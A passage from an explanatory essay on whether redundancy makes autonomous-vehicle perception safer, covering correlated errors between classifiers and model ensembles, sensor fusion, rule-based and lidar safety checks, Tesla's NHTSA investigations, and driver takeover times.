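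Knight and Leveson suspected that people make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had given them trouble, the answers were strikingly similar. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it (*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*).

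Two-version systems were already in use by then. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs produced different outputs. Both systems could respond safely to a conflict, but a car at 45 mph may not be able to.

*Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that language models have revived interest in the method because they make extra versions cheap to produce. But versions from one language model could easily share more faults than programs written by 27 students.

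### Why separate development doesn't mean separate failure

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained such results mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input $x$. For an image classifier, $\theta(x)$ would be the share of all the classifiers a company might have trained that get picture $x$ wrong, so $\theta$ is high for hard pictures and low for easy ones.

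Choose two versions at random and give them the same picture. For that particular picture their failures are independent, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. The overall chance of a joint failure is the average of this over all pictures:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

If two models failed independently, the probability that both misclassify a randomly chosen picture would be $(E[\theta])^2$, where $\theta$ is the picture's difficulty, meaning the probability that a model gets it wrong. The actual probability is higher by the variance of $\theta$, which is zero only if every picture is equally hard. Even models developed separately will therefore fail together more often than independence predicts if some pictures are harder than others.

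A small share of difficult images can have a very large effect. Suppose 99% of images have a 0.1% chance of error, and the other 1%, which might include people pushing bicycles, have a 50% chance.

1. One classifier's average error rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599, or about 0.6%.
2. If errors were independent, both classifiers would be wrong on 0.00599², or about one image in 28,000.
3. The actual rate is 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, or one image in 400.
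4. Joint errors are therefore about 70 times as common as independence predicts.

In this example, the second classifier is right on only 58% of the images the first gets wrong, compared with 99.4% if their errors were independent. Adding a third classifier and taking a majority vote lowers the error rate only from 0.60% to 0.50%, because the majority is still wrong half the time on the hard images. If the errors were independent, the rate would fall to 0.01%. If each classifier had a 70% chance of error on the hard images, a majority vote of three would be wrong on 78% of them.

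The formula is too pessimistic for classifiers in one respect. Eckhardt and Lee count any joint failure, even when the outputs differ, because they assume nobody could step in when a critical system fails. For a car that can slow down or ask for help, two different wrong labels are much less dangerous than two identical ones.

The formula also assumes that both models come from the same pool. If engineers deliberately made the second model unlike the first, by using other training images or another kind of input, different images might be hard for it. That is difficult to prove. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

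### Measuring how alike two sets of mistakes are

Two accurate classifiers will agree on most images whatever their errors look like, so researchers need a measure that allows for accuracy. Error consistency does this by applying Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, to whether each answer is right or wrong:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

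Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. A $\kappa$ of 1 means the models fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means their failures overlap no more than they would by chance. For ResNet-50 and VGG-16, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 86.2% and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 60.4%, so $\kappa$ is about 0.65.

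When two classifiers have the same error rate $e$, the share of one's errors that the other also makes is $e + \kappa(1 - e)$. With an error rate of 10%, that gives:

| Error consistency | Errors of the first that the second also makes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 28% |
| 0.4 | 46% |
| 0.65 | 69% |

Error consistency does not depend on which wrong label each model gives, so the last column is an upper limit on the errors that comparing the models' labels would miss.

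People and models make rather different mistakes. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 vision models and 19 people on photographs with six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from tiny unrelated pictures or covering it with stickers. The researchers chose distortions so unusual that even training data covering a large part of the web would probably not include them. People saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose one of 16 categories. Error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4.

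The best models were as accurate as the best people on three of the distortions and much more accurate on the other three. A few years earlier, people had still been far ahead. The case for a human check must therefore now rest on people making different mistakes from the models, rather than on people seeing better, at least in quick judgements of distorted pictures. In the table above, a person with an error consistency of 0.4 would correctly classify 54% of the images the model gets wrong, while a second network at 0.65 would correctly classify only 31%.

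*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports the same gap with milder distortions. People's errors resembled other people's much more than they resembled any model's. Models' errors were also more similar within a family than between families, though the paper does not establish whether design or training is the cause.

These comparisons need some caution because the 0.65 comes from ordinary photographs and the human figures come from distorted ones. The people in the *LAION-C* experiment also chose labels without first seeing a model's answer. A reviewer whose screen already shows "vehicle" might make errors much closer to the model's.

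### Seventeen models and about three voters

A company could also combine more than two models. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) combined 17 vision-language models from eight families and tested them on three sets of questions about pictures. Models in the same family share much of their design and training. The average correlation between two models' question-by-question scores was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them.

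The family effect is real but smaller than it may sound, since models from unrelated families also failed together much of the time. Bugaud estimated that the 17 models carry as much information as 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters, depending on the question set. A simpler formula he also uses helps explain why the number is so low. The effective number of voters among $n$ models with correlation $\rho$ is $n / (1 + (n-1)\rho)$, so five models with a correlation of 0.67 count as about 1.4.

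On VQAv2, a set of 20,001 questions, the best single model scored 86.3%. A vote that gave more weight to more accurate models scored 86.7%. Someone who could always pick the best answer from among the 17 would have scored 95.1%. The right answer was therefore often available, but voting seldom found it. Bugaud's breakdown shows where the benefit went:

| Type of question | Share of questions | Best model's score | Vote's score |
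|---|---|---|---|
| All models right | 41.6% | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| Best model right, majority right | 47.7% | 91.5% | 91.7% |
| Best model right, majority wrong | 2.5% | 78.9% | 0% |
| Best model wrong, some others right | 7.1% | 0% | 30.6% |
| No model right | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |

A right answer can score less than 100% because the test gives partial credit when its ten human annotators disagree. The vote gained about 2.2 points where the best model was wrong and lost about 2.0 where the majority outvoted that model. The 0% follows largely from how Bugaud defined that group, so the share of questions in the group is more informative. That share ranged from 1.5% to 6.5% across the three sets.

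Giving each family a single vote recovered 26 points on those questions but lost 1.5 points on the much larger group where the majority had been right, which cancels the gain. More elaborate weighting did better, and a small program trained to choose among the candidate answers improved on the ordinary vote by 0.6 to 2.5 points. None of these methods came close to the 95.1%. For human overseers, 17 matching answers are therefore much weaker evidence than 17 independent confirmations would be.

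### Shared errors also survive a change in the picture

The last section described monitors that alter a picture slightly and check whether the label stays the same. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that suggests these monitors do not catch the errors that a second model misses. They ran 44 classifiers on 500 ImageNet pictures, and then on new photographs of the same pictures displayed on a screen or printed on paper, with varying light and camera settings.

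For each wrong answer a model gave on an original picture, the researchers counted how many models from other families gave the same wrong answer. They then checked whether the first model still gave that answer for the new photographs.

| New photographs | Answer shared by at least 75% of other models | Answer shared by at most 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Of a screen | 61% persisted | 27% persisted |
| Of a print | 19% persisted | 6% persisted |

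The errors that a second model is least likely to expose are also the most likely to persist when the picture changes. A company that checked for errors both ways and multiplied the two miss rates would therefore underestimate how many errors pass both checks. Wei and colleagues note that they did not control for the models' confidence on the original pictures, which might explain both why models shared errors and why those errors persisted. The widely shared errors were also a minority, at about 300 cases compared with nearly 1,500 that few other models shared.

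Some of these shared answers may not be errors. When annotators later rechecked ImageNet's labels, they rejected the original label for 49 of the 473 pictures they could label. Incorrect labels probably also inflate the 10.7% of images that ResNet-50 and VGG-16 both got "wrong". Wei and colleagues plan to have people judge a sample of the persistent wrong answers, which would help to separate the models' shared errors from bad labels.

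### Second readers and learned error detectors

Large vision-language models can act as second readers for one another. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested this on a task in which models mark objects in a picture by clicking on them. Asking the same model twice was a poor check, because it usually clicked on the same wrong point again. Asking a different model was better:

| Model that made the error | Same wrong point on a second run | Same wrong point from a different model |
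|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 83% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.8 | 73% | 48% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 64% | 29% |

A different model also raised more alarms, so part of this gain came from setting more items aside. When both checks were adjusted to accept 93.1% of items, the different model caught 9 of GPT-6.1's 23 errors and the repeat run caught 6. With so few errors, the difference could easily be luck. The result still fits the pattern from older networks, in which a different model helps but misses a large share of errors.

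A learned error detector predicts whether the first model's label is wrong, rather than labelling the image again. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) added two such models to a classifier of skin lesions. The first flagged labels that were probably wrong. The second predicted whether a flagged error was dangerous, meaning that it confused a benign lesion with a malignant one. When the second model predicted a dangerous error, the program switched to the most probable diagnosis in the opposite category, benign or malignant.

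Dangerous errors fell from 220 to 145 among 1,512 test images, a drop of 34%. The two kinds of dangerous error did not fall equally:

| True lesion | Wrong label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Malignant | Benign | 67 | 70 |

All of the improvement on skin came from fewer false alarms. The number of cancers that the system called benign rose by three, and that is usually the worse mistake for a patient. On prostate tissue, the same method reduced missed cancers from 136 to 115, so the skin result isn't a general rule. Still, a single figure for "dangerous errors" can improve even when missed cancers increase.

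Both detectors use only the classifier's output probabilities, which give almost no sign of an error when the classifier assigns a probability of 99.7% to "vehicle" for a person pushing a bicycle.

### Rules that reason about the scene

Written rules might fail differently from neural networks because they can contain knowledge that a network may never have learned. In *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, Salay and Czarnecki (2022) propose a fast neural classifier backed by a slower reasoning program. They argue that a cyclist is defined as someone whom the cycle carries and who propels it by effort, rather than by appearance. A person walking beside a bicycle therefore doesn't qualify, even if the image looks similar. The reasoning program would test these conditions one by one with further questions about the image.

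Their example is a person walking a bicycle, whom the fast classifier labels "cyclist" with 55% confidence, "pedestrian" with 40% and "car" with 5%. If there is time, the slower reasoning program can work out which label is right. If not, the car can choose an action that is safe for both a cyclist and a pedestrian. But the reasoning program starts mainly when confidence is low, so it would never start at 99.7% for "vehicle". If a second model gave a different label, that conflict would be a better trigger in such cases.

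*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the behaviour of other drivers as evidence that doesn't depend on recognising the object. If several cars swerve out of a lane and there is no junction nearby, there is probably something in the lane. If traffic is crossing a junction from the side, the car's own light is probably red. When these rules conflict with the detector, the system follows the rules.

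In a driving simulator, the rules raised accuracy on red lights in all eight recordings, from 48% to 85% in one and from 35% to 41% in another. But in five of the eight, the detector alone had done worse than chance on a yes-or-no question. For stopped vehicles blocking the road, the combined system scored 100%, but every frame contained an obstruction and every recording had a group of cars changing lanes, so the test could not show whether the rule would raise false alarms. A version that used the rules only when the detector was uncertain found animals on the road in about 30% of the frames that contained them, while the detector alone found none.

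Kimbrell and colleagues also describe, but did not test, a rule for stop signs. If a group of cars ahead doesn't stop for what looks like a stop sign, the software discards the label, just as a sensible driver would conclude that the sign had been misread. But two nearby vehicles doing the same thing are enough to count as a group, so two drivers who illegally roll through a real stop sign could cause the car to discard a correct label.

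Some invented numbers show how weak the evidence is. Suppose the detector is right about 99 of every 100 stop signs it reports, 10% of drivers ignore a real one, and everyone drives on where there is none. The odds that a reported sign is real start at 99 to 1. If two drivers ignore it independently, the odds fall by a factor of 100, to about even, which is still a good reason to stop. But drivers are no more independent than classifiers are. If the second driver has a 50% chance of following the first through a real stop sign, the odds that the sign is real are about 5 to 1, and a rule that overrides the detector would be wrong in about five cases out of six.

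The same inference could lead a car to follow others illegally past a stopped school bus. Waymo's cars in Austin passed stopped school buses illegally even without such a rule. The inference is weaker still if the vehicles ahead are robotaxis from the same fleet, because they may all have misread the sign in the same way.

The rule is much safer if it can only add caution. A car that detects no sign, but detects every vehicle ahead stopping at the same empty corner, could slow down and check again. If those drivers broke the law and drove on, the rule would not trigger, and the car would be no worse off than without it. Kimbrell and colleagues mention a warning or a second look as alternatives to overriding the detector. Either would keep most of the benefit where there is other traffic, but on a quiet road at night, with one car and one pedestrian, there may be no other driver to learn from.

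## Whether a second kind of sensor helps when it disagrees with the cameras

Two image classifiers that receive the same picture make many of the same mistakes. Radar and lidar don't use the picture, so glare that hides a pedestrian from the cameras may not affect their measurements. How much radar and lidar help depends on how often they fail at the same time as the cameras, and on what the car does when only one kind of sensor reports an obstacle.

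### What each sensor measures

The weaknesses in this table come mostly from *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey by Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026).

| Sensor | What it measures | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The light reaching each pixel | Glare, darkness, fog, rain, dirt or damage on the lens |
| Lidar | Distance, from the return of laser light | Fog, rain, snow, airborne dust, surfaces that absorb the light, other cars' lidar |
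| Radar | Distance, speed and angle, from reflected radio waves | Echoes that bounce off several surfaces, clutter, interference from other radars, water or dust on the unit |

Lidar and radar send out their own light or radio waves, so darkness barely affects them, though neither can detect whether a traffic light is red. A camera can, but it has to estimate distance from the geometry of the image.

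Sensors can disagree because of faults in the car itself. Vibration and heat can shift a sensor's alignment, and the timing of two sensors can drift apart. If the lidar data are a tenth of a second older than the camera image, a car travelling at 45 mph will have moved two metres between the two measurements. The sensors will then place the same parked van two metres apart, and the software may report a conflict even though both detected the van.

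Fog is the hardest case for a car that relies on cameras and lidar. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule of thumb that haze cuts lidar's range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100. A lidar that reaches 75 metres in clear air would reach 7.5 metres in haze and 75 centimetres in dense fog. The rule is probably too pessimistic, at least for haze, because it treats the air as the only limit on range, while in clear air the returning light weakens mainly because it spreads out.

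*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) distinguishes misses from "ghosts", which are objects reported where there are none. According to the paper, bad weather may make a camera miss objects but make lidar report ghosts, because lidar's light reflects off particles in the air. Radar works well in bad weather but, unlike a camera, can be misled by irrelevant metal objects. These differences are encouraging because two sensors that fail in opposite directions won't both miss the same pedestrian, but Bansal and colleagues note that fog can also make lidar returns disappear. And if lidar reports ghosts in every fog bank, engineers may program the car to give it less weight in fog, which is when the cameras most need a check.

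### One model or separate channels

In early fusion, one neural network receives the data from all the sensors and produces a single list of objects. The alternative is to keep separate channels, as Mobileye does, and compare their lists at the end.

Early fusion can use evidence that would be too weak alone. A dim shape in the camera image and four lidar points in the same place might together be enough to detect a pedestrian, while separate camera and lidar channels might each discard their part. Possenti and colleagues cite research in which an early-fusion network improved detection in fog.

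The drawback of fusion is that it hides conflicts between sensors. Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying which sensor is faulty or why. A car could then drive for days with one bad sensor, and nobody would know until another failed. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for separate channels, starting from ordinary faults such as mud on the front camera or large metal plates in the road that interfere with the radar. Either fault can distort a fused system's only model of the surroundings, whereas separate channels leave the car with one complete model, and the conflict between them serves as a warning.

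A car with several kinds of sensors still needs a good rule for using their data. Uber's car in Tempe had cameras, radar and lidar, and it detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before hitting her.

### Braking on one report or on two

Suppose a car has a camera channel and a separate channel for radar and lidar. Each misses 1% of the obstacles in the car's path and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of clear stretches of road. The numbers are invented, and for now the two channels fail independently. The car could brake when either channel reports an obstacle:

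- It misses an obstacle only if both channels do, which happens 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time.
- It brakes for nothing if at least one channel raises a false alarm, which happens 1 − 0.999² = 0.2% of the time.

Or it could brake only when both channels report one:

- It misses an obstacle if at least one channel does, which happens 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of the time.
- It brakes for nothing only if both raise a false alarm, which happens 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0001% of the time.

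Under the "both" rule, a car with two channels misses almost twice as many obstacles as a car with one, so Musk's claim that conflicting sensors can reduce safety is true of some designs. Under the "either" rule, the second channel removes 99% of the misses but doubles the false alarms.

Clear road is far more common than an obstacle, so a small false alarm rate still produces many false alarms. If one stretch of road in 1,000 has an obstacle, these are the results over a million stretches:

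| Rule | Obstacles missed, out of 1,000 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 10 | 999 |
| Brake if either reports | 0.1 | 1,997 |
| Brake only if both report | 19.9 | 1 |

Going from one channel to the "either" rule prevents about 10 misses and adds about 1,000 false alarms. This is worthwhile if a miss does more than 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. It surely does when the miss is a pedestrian and the false alarm causes a brief, gentle slowdown, but that is less obvious when the false alarm makes a car stop dead on a freeway. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* treats misses as the main danger because needless caution causes no crash so long as other drivers keep a safe distance, but they don't always do so. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports two fatal US crashes that involved Teslas standing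 still in live lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons, so the public can't tell whether a false detection stopped either car.

The car could slow gently when one channel detects an obstacle, then brake hard if the second channel confirms it or the first detection persists. Slowing early has little downside and leaves more time for confirmation. Waiting for confirmation at full speed uses up the stopping distance, as Uber's one-second hold on braking did.

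### When the sensors fail together

The calculation changes if the two channels can fail for the same reason. Suppose a tenth of each channel's misses come from a condition that makes both fail, such as heavy snow.

1. The shared condition makes both channels miss 0.1% of obstacles.
2. Other causes make each channel miss a further 0.9%, independently. Both miss an obstacle in this way 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.008% of the time.
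3. Together that makes about 0.11%.

Misses under the "either" rule have risen from 0.01% to 0.11%, although each channel is as good as before. Halving the 0.9% in both channels would lower the total only from 0.108% to 0.102%, and adding a third channel with the same weakness to snow would lower it only to 0.100%. To reduce misses much further, the engineers would have to deal with the snow.

Shared false alarms weaken the "both" rule just as much. If a tenth of each channel's false alarms have a common cause, such as a cloud of steam that both channels register as a solid object, the rule's false-alarm rate rises from one in a million to about 100 in a million.

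Software can cause different sensors to fail together, as weather and hardware can. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reports that the algorithms for radar and lidar sometimes struggle to distinguish a stationary object from the background, which makes it more likely that both will miss it, even though one uses radio waves and the other laser light.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tried to measure how independent such channels can be. They trained networks on small pictures of letters, digits and everyday things, and varied the training data, the design and the starting weights. Even for the most diverse networks, the correlation between errors was close to 0.6. If two channels each miss a share $p$ of obstacles and their misses have correlation $\rho$, both miss

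$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

With $p$ at 1%, a correlation of 0.1 gives the 0.11% above. A correlation of 0.6 gives 0.6%, which is 60 times the figure for independent channels and not much better than the 1% for a single channel.

To imitate different sensors, Gottschalk and colleagues then gave the networks up to five flat projections of three-dimensional digits. This lowered the correlation more efficiently than varying the networks did, but the combined system still did much worse than it would have if the networks' errors were independent. Training the networks to disagree could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made each network less accurate. Projections of a digit are all the same kind of data, so a real camera and a real radar may well do better. The experiment supports the idea that different inputs help more than different networks, but it doesn't give a number that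 a car company could use.

Companies have a strong reason to assume independence anyway. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that, under their most favourable assumptions, labelling enough images to prove directly that a perception system meets a better-than-human standard would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

### Checks that ignore the label

A car can avoid hitting an object without identifying it. In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle and Hein distinguish doubt about whether an object exists from doubt about its type and doubt about its position and speed, and show that which doubts matter depends on how a rule is worded. Their example is the choice of whether to steer around something in the car's lane. The condition "there is an obstacle ahead" is true whether the software labels the object a tyre, debris or a parked car, so most wrong labels do no harm.

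When the car moves into the oncoming lane, a wrong label can cause danger even if the software detects the object. The car must first check that the lane is free of pedestrians for 20 grid squares ahead, of cars for 40 and of motorcycles for 60. Suppose a motorcycle is 50 squares away and the classifier labels it "car". The car finds no motorcycle within 60 squares and no car within 40, so it pulls out. Requiring the lane to be free of all objects for 60 squares would prevent this error, but the car would then wait behind the obstacle much more often.

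Perception Simplex, the system that Bansal and colleagues built, uses lidar for a check of this kind. It runs beside ordinary driving software, in their case Baidu's Apollo:

1. It follows the lidar points outward from the car along the ground. Where the slope between neighbouring points changes by more than 10 degrees, it counts what follows as an obstacle.
2. It compares these obstacles with the objects that the main software has detected.
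3. If the main software has missed one, the check works out whether the car and the obstacle could meet within the time the car needs to stop.
4. If they could, it brakes.

The obstacle finder uses geometry instead of a trained network, so Bansal and colleagues could prove what it will detect. From the detection range they derive a maximum safe speed,

$$v = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL,$$

where $a$ is the braking deceleration, $L$ the computing delay and $D$ the distance available for stopping. With $a$ = 7.5 m/s², a delay of a hundredth of a second and an obstacle the height of a car's rear end, their simulated lidar gave a limit of 17.71 m/s, or just under 40 mph. That corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 metres. If the rule of thumb for fog were right, the same lidar would allow about 27 mph in haze and 8 mph in dense fog.

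Bansal and colleagues tested the obstacle finder on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. By their automatic criteria, it detected 7,402 of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. They examined the other 163 by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. In 153 cases the human-drawn box was too large or in the wrong place, and in the other 10 the program had split one vehicle in two. The result is good, but the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves, and many of the 7,565 must be the same objects in successive frames. They then ran simulations in which the main software could not detect a vehicle in the car's path. The car did as well below the speed limit as one that braked from the first instant, but had more collisions above the limit.

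The guarantee covers stationary obstacles (and, trivially, those moving away) when the air is clear enough for the laser. The check can only brake, and cannot assess whether swerving would be better. It intervenes only when the main software fails to detect an object, so it misses confident errors in which an object is detected but mislabeled. Uber's software had detected the pedestrian in Tempe, and Waymo's had detected the utility pole in Phoenix, so Perception Simplex as designed would probably not have intervened in either case.

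A stricter version of the check could compare the car's planned path with every solid object, including those the main software already knows about. That should work for a pole, but people are harder to handle because anyone standing on a sidewalk could step into the road within the two or three seconds a car needs to stop. If the check assumes that everyone will step out, the car will drive very slowly down every busy street. Otherwise, it has to predict what each person will do, which depends partly on the label. Measured movement can partly replace the label in that prediction, as it might have in Tempe.

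Other information has no solid form. When a school bus flashes its red lights, the road beside it may be empty, so a check for solid objects finds no reason to stop. A plastic bag causes the opposite error, since it reflects laser light and may look like a reason to brake. The car needs labels to stop for the bus and drive over the bag. The sensible compromise is to make it harder for a label to cancel braking than to cause it, so that a car may ignore a solid object only on much stronger evidence than a single confident "bag" label.

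### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) (FSD), a Level 2 system, is the largest test of driving without radar or lidar. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating it in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002) covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured, and six more recent incidents for the agency to examine.

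When Tesla started to move to cameras alone in mid-2021, it added a runtime monitor, software meant to detect when poor visibility was degrading the cameras and to warn the driver. NHTSA suspects that this monitor fails, and the alleged defect is in the monitor rather than the lack of radar. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In further crashes that Tesla's responses revealed, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

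These look like the worst kind of silent error, in which the same condition blinds the cameras and goes undetected by the software meant to catch it. Radar could have given a separate signal, because a radar detection of a vehicle where the cameras detect none indicates that something is wrong. Glare has little effect on radar, and moving vehicles are among the easier objects for it to detect. NHTSA has not published enough about these nine crashes to show whether radar would have helped.

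Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA's closing summary of the preliminary stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that Tesla has also announced a technique called direct photon counting, which the company credits with eliminating the effect of glare. That could be true if the raw sensor data still contain the scene. Dense fog and dust, however, scatter light before it reaches the camera, and software cannot recover the detail lost this way.

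On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency demanded everything related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had handed over earlier, and wrote that it appears "particularly relevant" to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA doesn't describe the document's contents in the letter, and despite its suggestive title, the document could be a proposal that Tesla's engineers tested and rejected for good reasons. NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

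Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't establish a crash rate. People also crash in fog, and NHTSA's public documents don't compare FSD with human drivers or with cars that have radar. The true number may be higher than nine because limits in Tesla's data prevented a uniform search for such crashes and may have led to under-reporting.

Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) explains that an engineering analysis is the last investigative step before NHTSA decides what to do. The case still seems to be open. An article in the Chinese car column 试驾备忘录, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (5 December 2026), treated it as current, though the article ends with a notice that an AI generated it from public information.

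### Braking for nothing

A second investigation, more favorable to Tesla, began after drivers complained that their cars braked hard on open roads with adaptive cruise control on. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) records 354 complaints among an estimated 416,000 cars when the agency opened the case in February 2022. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, and the driver overrode the braking with the accelerator.

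NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026. By then it covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 incidents, but no collisions. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports that incidents had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, and the agency judged the demonstrated hazard low. It added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

This is fair evidence that a camera-only car can avoid most false braking, at least in clear weather. It also fits poorly with Musk's explanation of why Tesla removed radar. If conflicts between radar and cameras had been the main source of false alarms, complaints should have fallen after Tesla removed radar. Instead, NHTSA found that some of the pattern in the complaints and field data coincided with the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. The new software was immature then, and complaints also rose with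 publicity, so the timing doesn't prove that removing radar caused the problem.

The fall in complaints also doesn't show how Tesla achieved it. Its updates in February and March 2022 targeted unexpected braking. Engineers can reduce false alarms by improving detection or by requiring stronger evidence before the car brakes, but the second method would make the car miss more real obstacles. Drivers would be slower to notice that change than needless braking, because they can notice a missed obstacle only when one is in the car's path.

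### Data that would settle the dispute

NHTSA has asked for much of the information an outsider would need. Its requests include the miles driven each month in each driving mode, the distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and counts of correct and false results for both versions of the visibility monitor. It also asked about every update meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether each one affected the rate of missed detections.

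The detection distances alone would show whether a car is going too fast for its cameras. By the stopping formula used earlier for Uber's car, a car at 70 mph on dry asphalt needs about 99 metres to stop. If its cameras can detect a stopped vehicle in fog at only 60 metres, the car has to slow down, however good its classifier is.

A fair comparison also needs cars with radar. Tesla's change in 2021 makes this possible, since similar cars drove with and without radar. NHTSA has asked for any poor-visibility tests from before and after the switch. Getting an answer from crash records alone would take a long time, because researchers would need about 70 poor-visibility crashes across two groups of cars with equal mileage to show reliably that radar halves the number of these crashes per mile.

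A faster method is to fit a few thousand camera-only cars with radar and lidar that record but don't control the car. Both kinds of sensor would then encounter the same fog on the same roads. Reviewers could examine each conflict and count the obstacles that only the cameras detected, those that only the added sensors detected, and the false alarms from each. Obstacles that every sensor missed would leave no conflict to review, so engineers would also need a test track with known obstacles and artificial fog, dust and glare.

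Tesla's case against radar would fail for poor visibility if the radar detected vehicles that the cameras missed, early enough for the car to stop, and added few false alarms. If nearly all of the radar's extra detections were false, Musk would be right about that radar, though not necessarily about a better one.

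## Whether a person can correct the error in time

A driver has their own view of the road, so they can spot a pedestrian even if the car's cameras, radar and models have all failed to identify her correctly. A watchful driver can therefore serve as a last check, but only if they realise that the car is about to do the wrong thing and act while there is still room to stop.

### Takeover times and stopping distance

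Researchers usually study this in a simulator. The car drives itself until an alert tells the driver to take over, and the takeover time runs from the alert to the driver's first action on the brake or wheel. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. At 45 mph a car covers 20 metres a second and then needs another 28 metres to brake on dry asphalt:

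| Takeover time | Distance before the driver acts | Distance to a full stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 seconds (fastest condition) | 14 m | 42 m |
| 2.7 seconds (average) | 54 m | 82 m |
| 20 seconds (slowest condition) | 402 m | 430 m |

Uber's car in Tempe first detected the pedestrian 107 metres ahead. A driver alerted at that moment who took 2.7 seconds to react could have stopped with 25 metres to spare, but one who took four seconds would have needed the whole distance.

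These times make supervision look faster than it would be, because they mostly start at an alert and a confident error doesn't raise one. If the classifier labels an object "vehicle" with 99.7% confidence, the driver has to notice the error unaided, and most of the experiments don't include the time that takes. Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers were slower when the alert was only visual or there was none, and faster when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. A driver on the road may go months without a takeover. In a later review of 51 experiments, Weaver and DeLucia (2022) found that people took over less well after doing another task, especially if it used the same senses as driving, and that giving them extra information during the takeover didn't help.

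In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues studied something closer to a silent error. People supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track until it failed to respond to a stationary car or a rubbish bag in its path. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking straight at it. The researchers attribute the crashes to drivers expecting the car to deal with the object, though some drivers may have judged that a bag was harmless. Cameras that check where a driver is looking would not have prevented these crashes.

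### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

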